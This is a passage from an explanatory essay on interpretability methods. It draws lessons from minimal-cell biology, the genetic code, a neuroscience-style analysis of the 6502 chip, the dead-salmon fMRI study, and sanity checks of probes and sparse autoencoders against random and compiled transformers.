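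Mushegian and colleagues suggest that in some cases the cell may not need the gene's protein at all. A transposon that lands in one gene can disturb its neighbours, and that damage may be what harms the cell. Similarly, ablating a unit in a network can hurt performance by disturbing later layers, even if the unit had no role in the task. Damage to neighbouring genes does not explain every case, and at least two of the immunity-like genes appear to be essential in their own right.

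### Simulating the minimal cell

A small, well-studied cell is a good candidate for the kind of formal description Lazebnik wanted. Breuer and colleagues built a model of syn3A's metabolism with 338 reactions and 304 small molecules. They assumed that the amounts of these molecules stay steady and calculated the reaction rates that allow the most growth within set limits. To test a gene, they deleted its reactions and checked whether the model could still grow. Every gene that was essential in the model was at least quasi-essential in the transposon experiments. The overall agreement was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted growth rate was less certain because nobody had measured how fast syn3A takes up glucose, and the researchers had to use a figure from a related bacterium.

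The metabolic model covers only 155 genes, about a third of the total. *Ten future challenges for synthetic biology* describes a broader simulation of another bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*. That simulation combined models of all the key processes into one cell cycle and could predict the effects of deleting genes.

Other researchers model the cell's physical structure. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* simulates syn3A's chromosome in three dimensions at a resolution of ten DNA letters, including while the cell is copying it. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) built a model of all of syn3A for molecular dynamics, which calculates how particles move under the forces between them. They presented it as a step towards following the cell through time. In 2026, *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale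 molecular models with Bentopy* described a model with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. This model is half as wide as a real syn3A cell, with about an eighth of the volume, and leaves out small molecules for which the researchers had no suitable parameters.

Even a very detailed structural model can show a protein's shape and position without explaining what the protein does. A model of the cell's chemistry is more helpful because it can show that something is missing. Syn3.0 has genes for processing certain sugars, but biologists had not found the protein that brings those sugars into the cell. Mushegian and colleagues used this gap to suggest a role for one of their 16 genes, though they call this speculation. Lazebnik had predicted that formal descriptions would help in this way.

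### The genetic code

Biologists solved one problem of this kind very quickly. A cell makes proteins by reading RNA, a chain built from four kinds of chemical letter, three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies one of 20 amino acids or a signal such as "stop". There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, and in 1961 nobody knew what any of them meant.

The American Chemical Society's *Deciphering the Genetic Code* describes how Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei matched the first codon to an amino acid. They filled 20 test tubes with a bacterial extract that could still make protein, and added all 20 amino acids to each, with a different one radioactive in each tube. On 27 May 1961, Matthaei added synthetic RNA made only of the letter U. Sharrer reports in *The Scientist* that the tube with radioactive phenylalanine made radioactive protein, which meant that UUU codes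 for phenylalanine.

The rest took five years. *Deciphering the genetic code* (Nirenberg, 2004) describes two stages. In the first, researchers used RNA with its letters in random order. If the RNA contains three Us for every G, UUU should make up 27/64 of the codons, and each codon with two Us and one G should make up 9/64. An amino acid that enters the protein a third as often as phenylalanine therefore probably has a codon with two Us and one G, but the experiment can't show whether that codon is UUG, UGU or GUU. In the second stage, Nirenberg used a simple new test to find the order, which he presented in 1964 (*The Forgotten Code Cracker*, Scientific American). By 1966 he had deciphered all 64 codons, with key contributions from Robert Holley and Har Gobind Khorana.

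The genetic code was unusually well suited to experiment. It is a table with 64 entries, so the researchers could chart their progress and know when they had finished. They could also make the input RNA themselves and test it outside the living cell. RNA made only of U contains the same codon wherever reading begins, so the result left little room for argument. The table is nearly the same in all living things, though *Mycoplasma mycoides* reads one of the usual stop codons as an amino acid.

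Researchers can choose a trained network's inputs just as freely, but they have no equivalent of the codon chart to fill in, because they lack a known list of the network's features. A feature's effect can also change from one prompt to the next, whereas UUU codes for phenylalanine in almost any messenger RNA.

The finished table lets biologists translate a gene into a chain of amino acids, but it doesn't show what the resulting protein does in the cell. Fifty years after Nirenberg completed the table, Hutchison and colleagues knew the full sequence of a living cell's genome but didn't know what 149 of its genes did.

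## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a story about brain research similar to Lazebnik's imagined account of biologists taking a radio apart. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and picks out the few with a specific video problem. She finds that their damage overlaps on the video card and correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display a picture. Brown asks whether she now understands how the computer works.

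In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording analysed a simulated microprocessor with seven methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers already know how such a chip works, so a good method should bring a researcher closer to the engineers' account.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975. It and a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wires using software and hand labelling. This produced a map of 3,510 transistors and their connections, the chip's equivalent of a connectome. The project inferred another 1,018 supporting transistors from the circuit's layout, because the photographs did not capture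 the layer that would have shown them.

A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. With the map, programmers could write a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. They simulated ten seconds of each, which produced more than 250 frames per game. The games ran without player input because the simulator was too slow and the hardware for the controls had not been reconstructed.

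The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covered every mapped transistor and had no noise. If a lack of data is the main obstacle in neuroscience, as many neuroscientists believe, these conditions should have been ideal for its methods.

### What engineers know about the chip

An engineer explains the chip in layers. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A few gates make a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry from the column to the right. The sum is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are. So 1 + 1 with no incoming carry gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, because two is written 10 in binary. Eight of these adders in a row can add two eight-digit binary numbers.

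That row belongs to the arithmetic logic unit, which does the chip's arithmetic. The chip keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals send them through the adder and store the result. Then the chip reads the next instruction in the long list that makes up a game.

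Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards this account. They did not need the methods to explain every transistor, and few people could have checked such an explanation. According to Visual6502, many people understand the 6502's instructions, but almost nobody except its designers understands how the physical chip carries them out.

### Sorting transistors by their connections

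The first method used only the wiring diagram. It groups parts with similar patterns of connection, taking into account how far apart they are. Jonas and Kording had developed it in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) to find types of neuron in a connectome, and had also tried it on a region of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers.

The method found sensible groups. One contained transistors that hold a digital state in time with the chip's clock. Two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires. The 2014 paper presents these as types that computer architects would recognise. In 2017 Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive". The mapped transistors are all of one physical type, so the groups reflect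 each transistor's place in the circuit. The algorithm does not name the groups, and a computer architect can name them only because they already know what registers and inverters are. The algorithm's output also does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

They did not conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, since they could not have simulated the chip without one.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

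Next, they lesioned the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and counted a game as broken if the chip never drew its first frame. Neuroscientists lesion parts of the brain to find out whether a behaviour depends on them.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
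| One game fails | 186 | 5% |

The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so the published figures contain a small error. Checking whether a game still starts is also a weak test, because the game could draw its first frame and crash a second later.

Some of the 186 transistors in the last row stop only *Donkey Kong*. The game can't start if one of these transistors is stuck on, which is a causal finding and stronger than a correlation. But no transistor in the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. They carry out simple operations that any program might use, so a neuroscientist who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be mistaken.

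Suppose, for example, that a transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column of an addition to the next, and that the carry is lost when the transistor is stuck on. If *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* will fail. The lesion data fit this explanation and the idea that the transistor is for *Donkey Kong* equally well. But a researcher who thinks the transistor is for *Donkey Kong* will expect a fourth game to start normally, while one who knows about the carry will expect that game to fail if it needs the carry before its first frame.

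The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming, in a blog post quoted by NOI Group, recalled being warned as a psychology student that if a radio whistles when someone removes a part, that doesn't mean the part was there to stop the whistling. People who study trained networks can make the same mistake. If ablating a unit harms a model's arithmetic but none of the other tasks the researcher tested, the unit may be for arithmetic, or it may do something more general that only the arithmetic questions needed.

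Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they had isolated one operation, for instance by making the chip do the same sum at every step. They could in principle have written a program to do this, but they kept using the games because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain.

### Recording the chip's activity

The other five methods used recordings. To apply them, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike.

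Jonas and Kording computed tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of a stimulus. For each pixel that *Space Invaders* drew, they counted a transistor's spikes over the 100 preceding time steps and plotted the count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some were most active at a particular brightness and less active above or below it. Yet none of the five transistors they presented has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. If the program draws dark areas while running one routine and bright areas while running another, any transistor that is busier in one of the routines will look tuned to brightness.

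Then they looked for coordination among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet the whole group showed patterns of joint activity that independent transistors would hardly ever have produced. The one-bit adder shows how this can happen. With no incoming carry, its sum S is 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. If A and B are random, knowing one of the three values gives no information about either of the others, so every pair is uncorrelated. But the three together always contain an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 or 110), which three independent signals would do only half the time.

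Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in real neurons, and often hope to learn from this pattern how the neurons interact. The chip's very simple interactions produce much the same statistics, so researchers can infer little from the statistics about what kind of interaction produced them.

Neuroscientists also record local field potentials, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching in several regions of the chip. The averages resembled brain signals in that each region had its own rhythms and power fell with frequency roughly as it does in the brain. Some neuroscientists take this fall in power as a sign that the brain keeps itself close to a tipping point between order and disorder, and they take rhythms as clues to how regions communicate.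 In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation, and few engineers would describe a processor as close to a tipping point. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

### Granger causality

They used the same regional averages to ask which parts of the chip influence which. Granger causality compares two predictions of a signal Y:

- Model 1 predicts Y(t) from Y(t−1), Y(t−2), …, Y(t−20).
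- Model 2 uses the same values and adds X(t−1), X(t−2), …, X(t−20).

If Model 2 is more accurate, researchers say that X "Granger-causes" Y. The version in this study also accounted for the other regions and looked back 20 steps, the length that suited the data. Despite its name, the method measures prediction, not causation. Adding barometer readings to past rainfall improves predictions of rain, but a falling barometer doesn't cause rain.

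The chip gave a rare chance to check the answers. The accumulator in this table is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.

| What the analysis suggested | What happens in the chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | It does |
| The registers influence the accumulator | They do |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong* | They decode independently |
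| The accumulator does not influence the registers during *Pitfall* | It does |

Two of these four are right. Researchers studying a brain would have no such table and might well believe all four. Even a fully correct table would only show which regions affect which, not what they compute.

In *PLOS Science Wednesday*, an online question-and-answer session, Jonas and Kording (2017) discussed how this confusion persists. Kording said that statisticians who work on such methods know the methods do not measure causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to read the results causally.

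### Reducing 3,510 signals to six

The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses, with no negative numbers allowed:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ w(i,1) × h(1,t) + … + w(i,6) × h(6,t)

Here each h is a time course that all the transistors share, and w is how strongly a particular transistor shows it. Jonas and Kording chose six time courses by hand because that gave the most interpretable results. They compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

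This was the most successful of the recording methods, because it found real signals that the chip uses. But the clock ticks whatever the chip is computing, so finding it reveals little about how the chip adds or decodes. Jonas and Kording could label the six components only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with. They presented the clearest of the 150 possible matches.

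Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also have to name the parts they find. The chip's clock shows that a part can be real and correctly named yet explain very little.

### Would real neuroscientists have done better?

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT before publication. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some people there said they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Jonas later joked that many colleagues accepted his criticism of every method except the one they used.

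The straw-man complaint is partly justified. Neuroscientists generally form a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it, and rarely record everything and then wait for an algorithm to explain it. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) object in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour. They think that even a complete recording of a real game and better algorithms would not have helped, because the researchers would still have had no hypothesis about which patterns mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game, noting how shapes move, how the score changes and what the joystick does. She would then ask what the chip must do to produce all this, and only then look for the parts that do it.

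Krakauer and colleagues give the example of the barn owl, which locates sounds in the dark partly by the difference in arrival time at its two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do this with delays and coincidence detectors. Suppose a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right. A neuron that fires only when both signals arrive together will respond if the path from the left ear is 100 microseconds slower, so which neuron fires indicates where the sound is. Researchers later largely confirmed this scheme in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found it by recording and staining neurons without the theory. Gerbils solve the same problem in a different way, so researchers still needed experiments to check whether an animal uses the mechanism the theory describes.

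Jonas and Kording largely agree with this objection. They describe their paper as a test of "naïve use" of the methods, and in the question-and-answer session Jonas praised Krakauer's paper and said that neuroscience too often neglects formal descriptions of behaviour. The study is therefore good evidence against collecting everything and hoping that understanding will follow, but weaker evidence against neuroscience as practised by a careful laboratory, which would have tested a "Donkey Kong transistor" on another game. Both conclusions are limited because Jonas and Kording, who already knew how the processor worked, judged for themselves whether each result amounted to understanding, and nobody gave the recordings to neuroscientists who knew nothing about processors.

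### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A computer's program is separate from its chip, and the same chip can run many programs, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. By this argument, lesioning the 6502 was a strange way to study *Donkey Kong*, because the game differs from *Pitfall* in its program, which was stored in memory and not changed by the lesions.

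This is a good explanation of why the lesion results were misleading, but it only partly defends lesion studies, because a brain may also have general-purpose circuits that many behaviours share, and the effects of damaging one would be just as easy to misread. Trained networks are closer to Sejnowski's description of the brain. In Olah's comparison with compiled programs, the weights are the instructions, so ablating a unit is more like damaging the program than the processor. But the unit could still be part of a circuit that, like an adder, serves many tasks.

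Sejnowski also pointed out that brains are variable, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolved over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It is deterministic and has far fewer parts than a brain, and researchers can lesion each part cleanly. They see little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to do better on a brain.

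That reply is convincing about noise, size and spare circuits, but less so about specialisation. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than a processor. If part of the brain is devoted to recognising faces, damaging it will mostly affect face recognition, so inferring the part's function from the damage will be roughly right. A general-purpose chip is close to the worst case for that inference. How far the result carries over to a brain or a trained network therefore depends on how specialised its parts are, which researchers can't determine by studying the 6502.

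Another complaint was that three games are too few. In the question-and-answer session, a reader suggested that we learn more from lesions in monkeys, because monkeys do so many things that researchers can show that damage affects reaching but not grasping. Jonas answered that a processor can in principle run any program, though he accepted that this small one was more like a worm than a mouse or a human. More games would have helped. With a hundred, few lesions would have stopped only one game, and the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor" would have largely disappeared. But the researchers would still have had only a longer table of which lesions stop which games, and they would still have had to work out that the chip contains adders.

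### Methods that do find adders

Enthusiasts have learned a great deal about this same processor. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* collects their analyses. They have named and tabulated all 256 possible instruction codes, including unsupported ones, and worked out the timing of the processor's data paths. The enthusiasts could do this because they knew what a processor is and which parts to expect.

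Hardware security researchers have turned such knowledge into algorithms. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, describes programs that search a chip's wiring for signs of particular circuits. Some reconstruct adders from patterns of XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, as the sum in a one-bit adder does. Others look for the registers that record which step a circuit has reached. The next step depends on the current one, so the wires from these registers often loop back to them. It is still hard to combine the results of different tools, and to recover an algorithm when the circuit's behaviour depends on the data.

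These programs start from much the same kind of wiring diagram that Jonas and Kording had, but the people who wrote them knew what an adder looks like. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the 6502 study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and the reverse engineers' success supports that. The argument also fits Jonas and Kording's own statement that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any. They claimed only that the methods then in use would not lead a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor.

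Interpretability researchers have no such catalogue of standard parts, so they often have to discover a part and work out its function at the same time. Work on the curve circuits in InceptionV1 suggests that this is possible, though it helped that the researchers already knew what a curve looks like.

Jonas and Kording both still saw value in large datasets. In the question-and-answer session a month after publication, Jonas said connectomics was incredibly important, because a good anatomical map could help researchers choose between existing theories of the senses and movement. He was most enthusiastic about techniques that test a specific hypothesis in hours. Kording did not mind researchers measuring tuning curves or Granger causality, but he objected to thousands of laboratories repeating such measurements before anyone knew what they meant. Two years later, he and Lillicrap made a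 similar argument about trained networks.

They also proposed that neuroscientists test new methods on a processor before using them on a brain. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) discusses the study in considering how to develop better analysis methods, and notes that computational neuroscientists and AI researchers already test new methods on standard datasets or artificial data with known properties. A processor is a harder test than most artificial data because its parts interact in complicated ways over time and the correct explanation of how it works has several levels.

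## Controls that expose false findings: a dead salmon, untrained networks and compiled transformers

Jonas and Kording ran neuroscience methods on a chip whose workings engineers already knew. Researchers can also run a method on something with nothing to find. If the method produces a finding anyway, they have reason to be wary of similar findings elsewhere.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

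In 2009 a group of psychologists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity and divides the scan into small boxes called voxels. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes how they showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs came in blocks of four, with 12 seconds of rest after each block.

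The researchers tested each voxel separately for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001), and if the voxel belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. By this standard, the salmon had an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in its brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

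A threshold of 1 in 1,000 sounds strict, but an fMRI study involves a great many tests. Bennett and colleagues put a typical scan at 130,000 voxels, and the human brain at about 60,000 of them. If nothing is happening in any voxel, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold:

- whole scan: 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 voxels
- brain only: 60,000 × 0.001 = 60 voxels

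These totals are for human scans, and a salmon's brain fills far fewer voxels. Requiring a minimum cluster size helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals, so false positives form clusters too. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations of pure noise in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "active" clusters almost every time.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive in the scan below 5% would require a threshold of 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004, for each of the 130,000 voxels. This is usually too strict for fMRI because neighbouring voxels are alike, so Bennett and colleagues used two milder corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the scan (the family-wise error rate), and the other limits the expected share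 of false positives among the voxels called active (the false discovery rate). The salmon had no active voxels with either limit set at 5%, or even at 25%.

### False positives in living brains

One fish can't show how often a method produces false findings. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues measured this using publicly available scans of people resting with no task to do. They analysed the scans as if there had been a task, so any brain activity the analysis linked to it was a false positive.

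Many researchers look for clusters by marking every voxel above a first threshold, then testing whether any group of adjacent marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. The rationale, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, is that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass the threshold by chance than a single voxel is. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* reports that, in Eklund's tests, the standard formulas controlled false positives acceptably when researchers judged voxels by the height of their response, but failed when they judged clusters by size after setting a low first threshold. So some researchers who had corrected for multiple comparisons still had more false positives than they thought.

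Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) objected in *Cluster failure* that the result depends heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans. Eklund's team had left this at the default of 2 × 2 × 2 mm. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered several criticisms with further tests in *Cluster failure revisited*.

Researchers were slow to adopt corrections. Every major fMRI package already included them when the salmon was scanned, but Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. *Can Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Generate Valid Clinical Neuroimaging Reports?*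 (Beisteiner, 2017) notes that a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping issued recommendations for replicable research in 2016. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections. It probably helped, though most of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had already used a correction.

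### Untrained networks

The closest thing to a dead salmon in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has the same layers as the trained network but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small demonstration with a randomised copy of BERT, a language model from Google. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activity correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activity, also did better than chance.

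Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it won't explain away a successful probe. Suppose the word "terrible" appears mostly in negative reviews. A random network turns it into a meaningless pattern of activity, but into much the same pattern each time, and a probe can learn which reviews contain that pattern. The information is present, even though the network has not worked out anything about sentiment. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's score with its scores on randomised networks as well as with guessing:

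p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101. Twenty randomised networks are just enough to get p below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each:

| What the probe reads | Model | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that reliably beat randomised networks |
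|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | All | Final layers |

In the geography test, the randomised networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. A probe could already predict locations from these with an explained variance of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this figure to about 0.38, and the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model had learned some geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would instead have tested whether training taught the model any geography at all.

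*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would specify which questions the explanation should answer (such as what the network outputs after a given ablation), what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. They would then report its average error over those questions, with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with randomised networks. This would not help when several circuits fit one network equally well, which the paper regards as the deeper problem. The proposal exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, so it allows the open-ended observation that Lindsey and colleagues defend, as long as nobody presents it as a test.

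### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this control on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones
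- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

They expected only the noise version to score at chance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and described what they had in common. It then received new passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance and 1 is perfect.

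In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. The autoencoder reproduced the network's activity roughly as well for randomised models as for trained ones.

The earlier example of colours stored as arrows on a plane suggests one reason. Multiplying every point by a random table of weights, W, turns and stretches the plane. The three arrows then point in new directions, but each mixture still contains the same amount of each arrow. If x = Dz, where z lists the amounts of the features and D holds their arrows, then Wx = (WD)z. Language is full of sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network can pass much of that structure on for an autoencoder to find. Heap and colleagues also saw signs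 in toy experiments that random networks make activity sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

They did find a difference that the description test had missed. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on one token. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. Features in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. One of them, from a model that had not begun training, responded to "trainers" whether the word meant running shoes or machines for training people. Such features score well because they are easy to describe.

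Other evidence limits the conclusion. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others in which description scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the way that words are. They also say that their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. Their paper was originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the present title makes a narrower claim about the scores.

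Researchers can also randomise part of the autoencoder and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this with the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In a test of whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, the baseline scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

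That baseline left the directions more room to learn than it may seem, because a direction 37 degrees from its starting point can combine 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of a learned one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so training the directions did matter for those two measures. More worryingly, completely random directions did as well as trained ones at one setting of a third test, which used the single best feature to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, as some voxels do in a brain scan.

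### Compiling a known answer into a transformer

An untrained network can reveal false positives, but it can't show whether a method finds a mechanism that is there. Researchers need a network with a known mechanism to test that. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, makes such networks by turning a program into a transformer's weights without training.

The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Suppose a program has to report, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Tracr handles it roughly like this:

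1. It lists the program's variables. One records whether the current letter is an x, and another holds the fraction.
2. It gives each variable its own direction or set of directions in the residual stream.
3. It turns operations on a single position, such as checking whether a letter is an x, into the weights of an MLP layer.
4. It turns operations that combine positions into attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately. Here the head attends equally to every position so far and averages the values it finds.
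5. It puts these parts in order, so that each variable is ready before a later layer needs it.

For the text "a x x b", the MLP layer writes 0, 1, 1, 0, and the attention head averages these to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A researcher can check any proposed circuit in the finished network against the program.

Weights made this way look nothing like trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 85 transformers trained by gradient descent to follow programs compiled by Tracr. The method assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network. During training, it runs the network on two inputs and copies that part's activity from one run into the other. The network is trained to give the answer the program would give if the variable were copied in the same way. In the example, copying the x-checks from "x x x x" into "a x x b" should change the final answer from 1/2 to 1. The training also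 penalises the network if swapping activity in the unassigned parts changes its answer. The resulting network has trained weights and a known circuit. One additional model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, predicts the right name at the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

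### How well methods recover what researchers planted

Researchers can test methods for finding features on artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of features and the right sparsity. Every feature was equally common in one version of the data, while in a more realistic version the most common feature appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. Heap and colleagues had earlier run an easier test of this kind.

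| Test | Dimensions | Planted features | Active at once | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 256 | 512 | About 5 | Nearly all, at the right sparsity setting |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common | 100 | 3,200 | About 20 | 99.9% by TopK, almost none by three other types |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare | 100 | 3,200 | About 20 | 43% by TopK, 7–9% by three other types |

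TopK autoencoders allow only a fixed number of active features for each input. Their near-perfect result when all features were equally common shows the task was possible. The other types still reached an explained variance of about 0.67 in that test, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have thought they were working reasonably well. In the harder version, all four types reached about 0.71 but found almost only the most common features.

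These numbers may understate how well autoencoders recover features in real networks. The planted data had one active feature for every five dimensions. In the experiments on Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions at each position, the autoencoders used between 80 and 320 features at once, or at most about one for every seven dimensions. But the planted features were independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations in real networks would make recovery harder.

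Circuits have a separate problem, which lies in the score that search programs use to choose between candidates. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how closely the network's output matches the original when the signals from outside the circuit are replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this score on ten InterpBench models and on four previously studied tasks in ordinary language models. They started from the known or published circuit and swapped anywhere from one part to 75% of its parts for others, keeping the size the same. Then they compared pairs of altered circuits. The table gives the range, across tasks, of how often faithfulness gave the better score to the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's own answers on new prompts.

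| What replaced the other signals | Four ordinary tasks | Ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 4.4–7.8% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Average activity | 6.2–24.7% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 18.6–53.4% | 8.4–70.2% |

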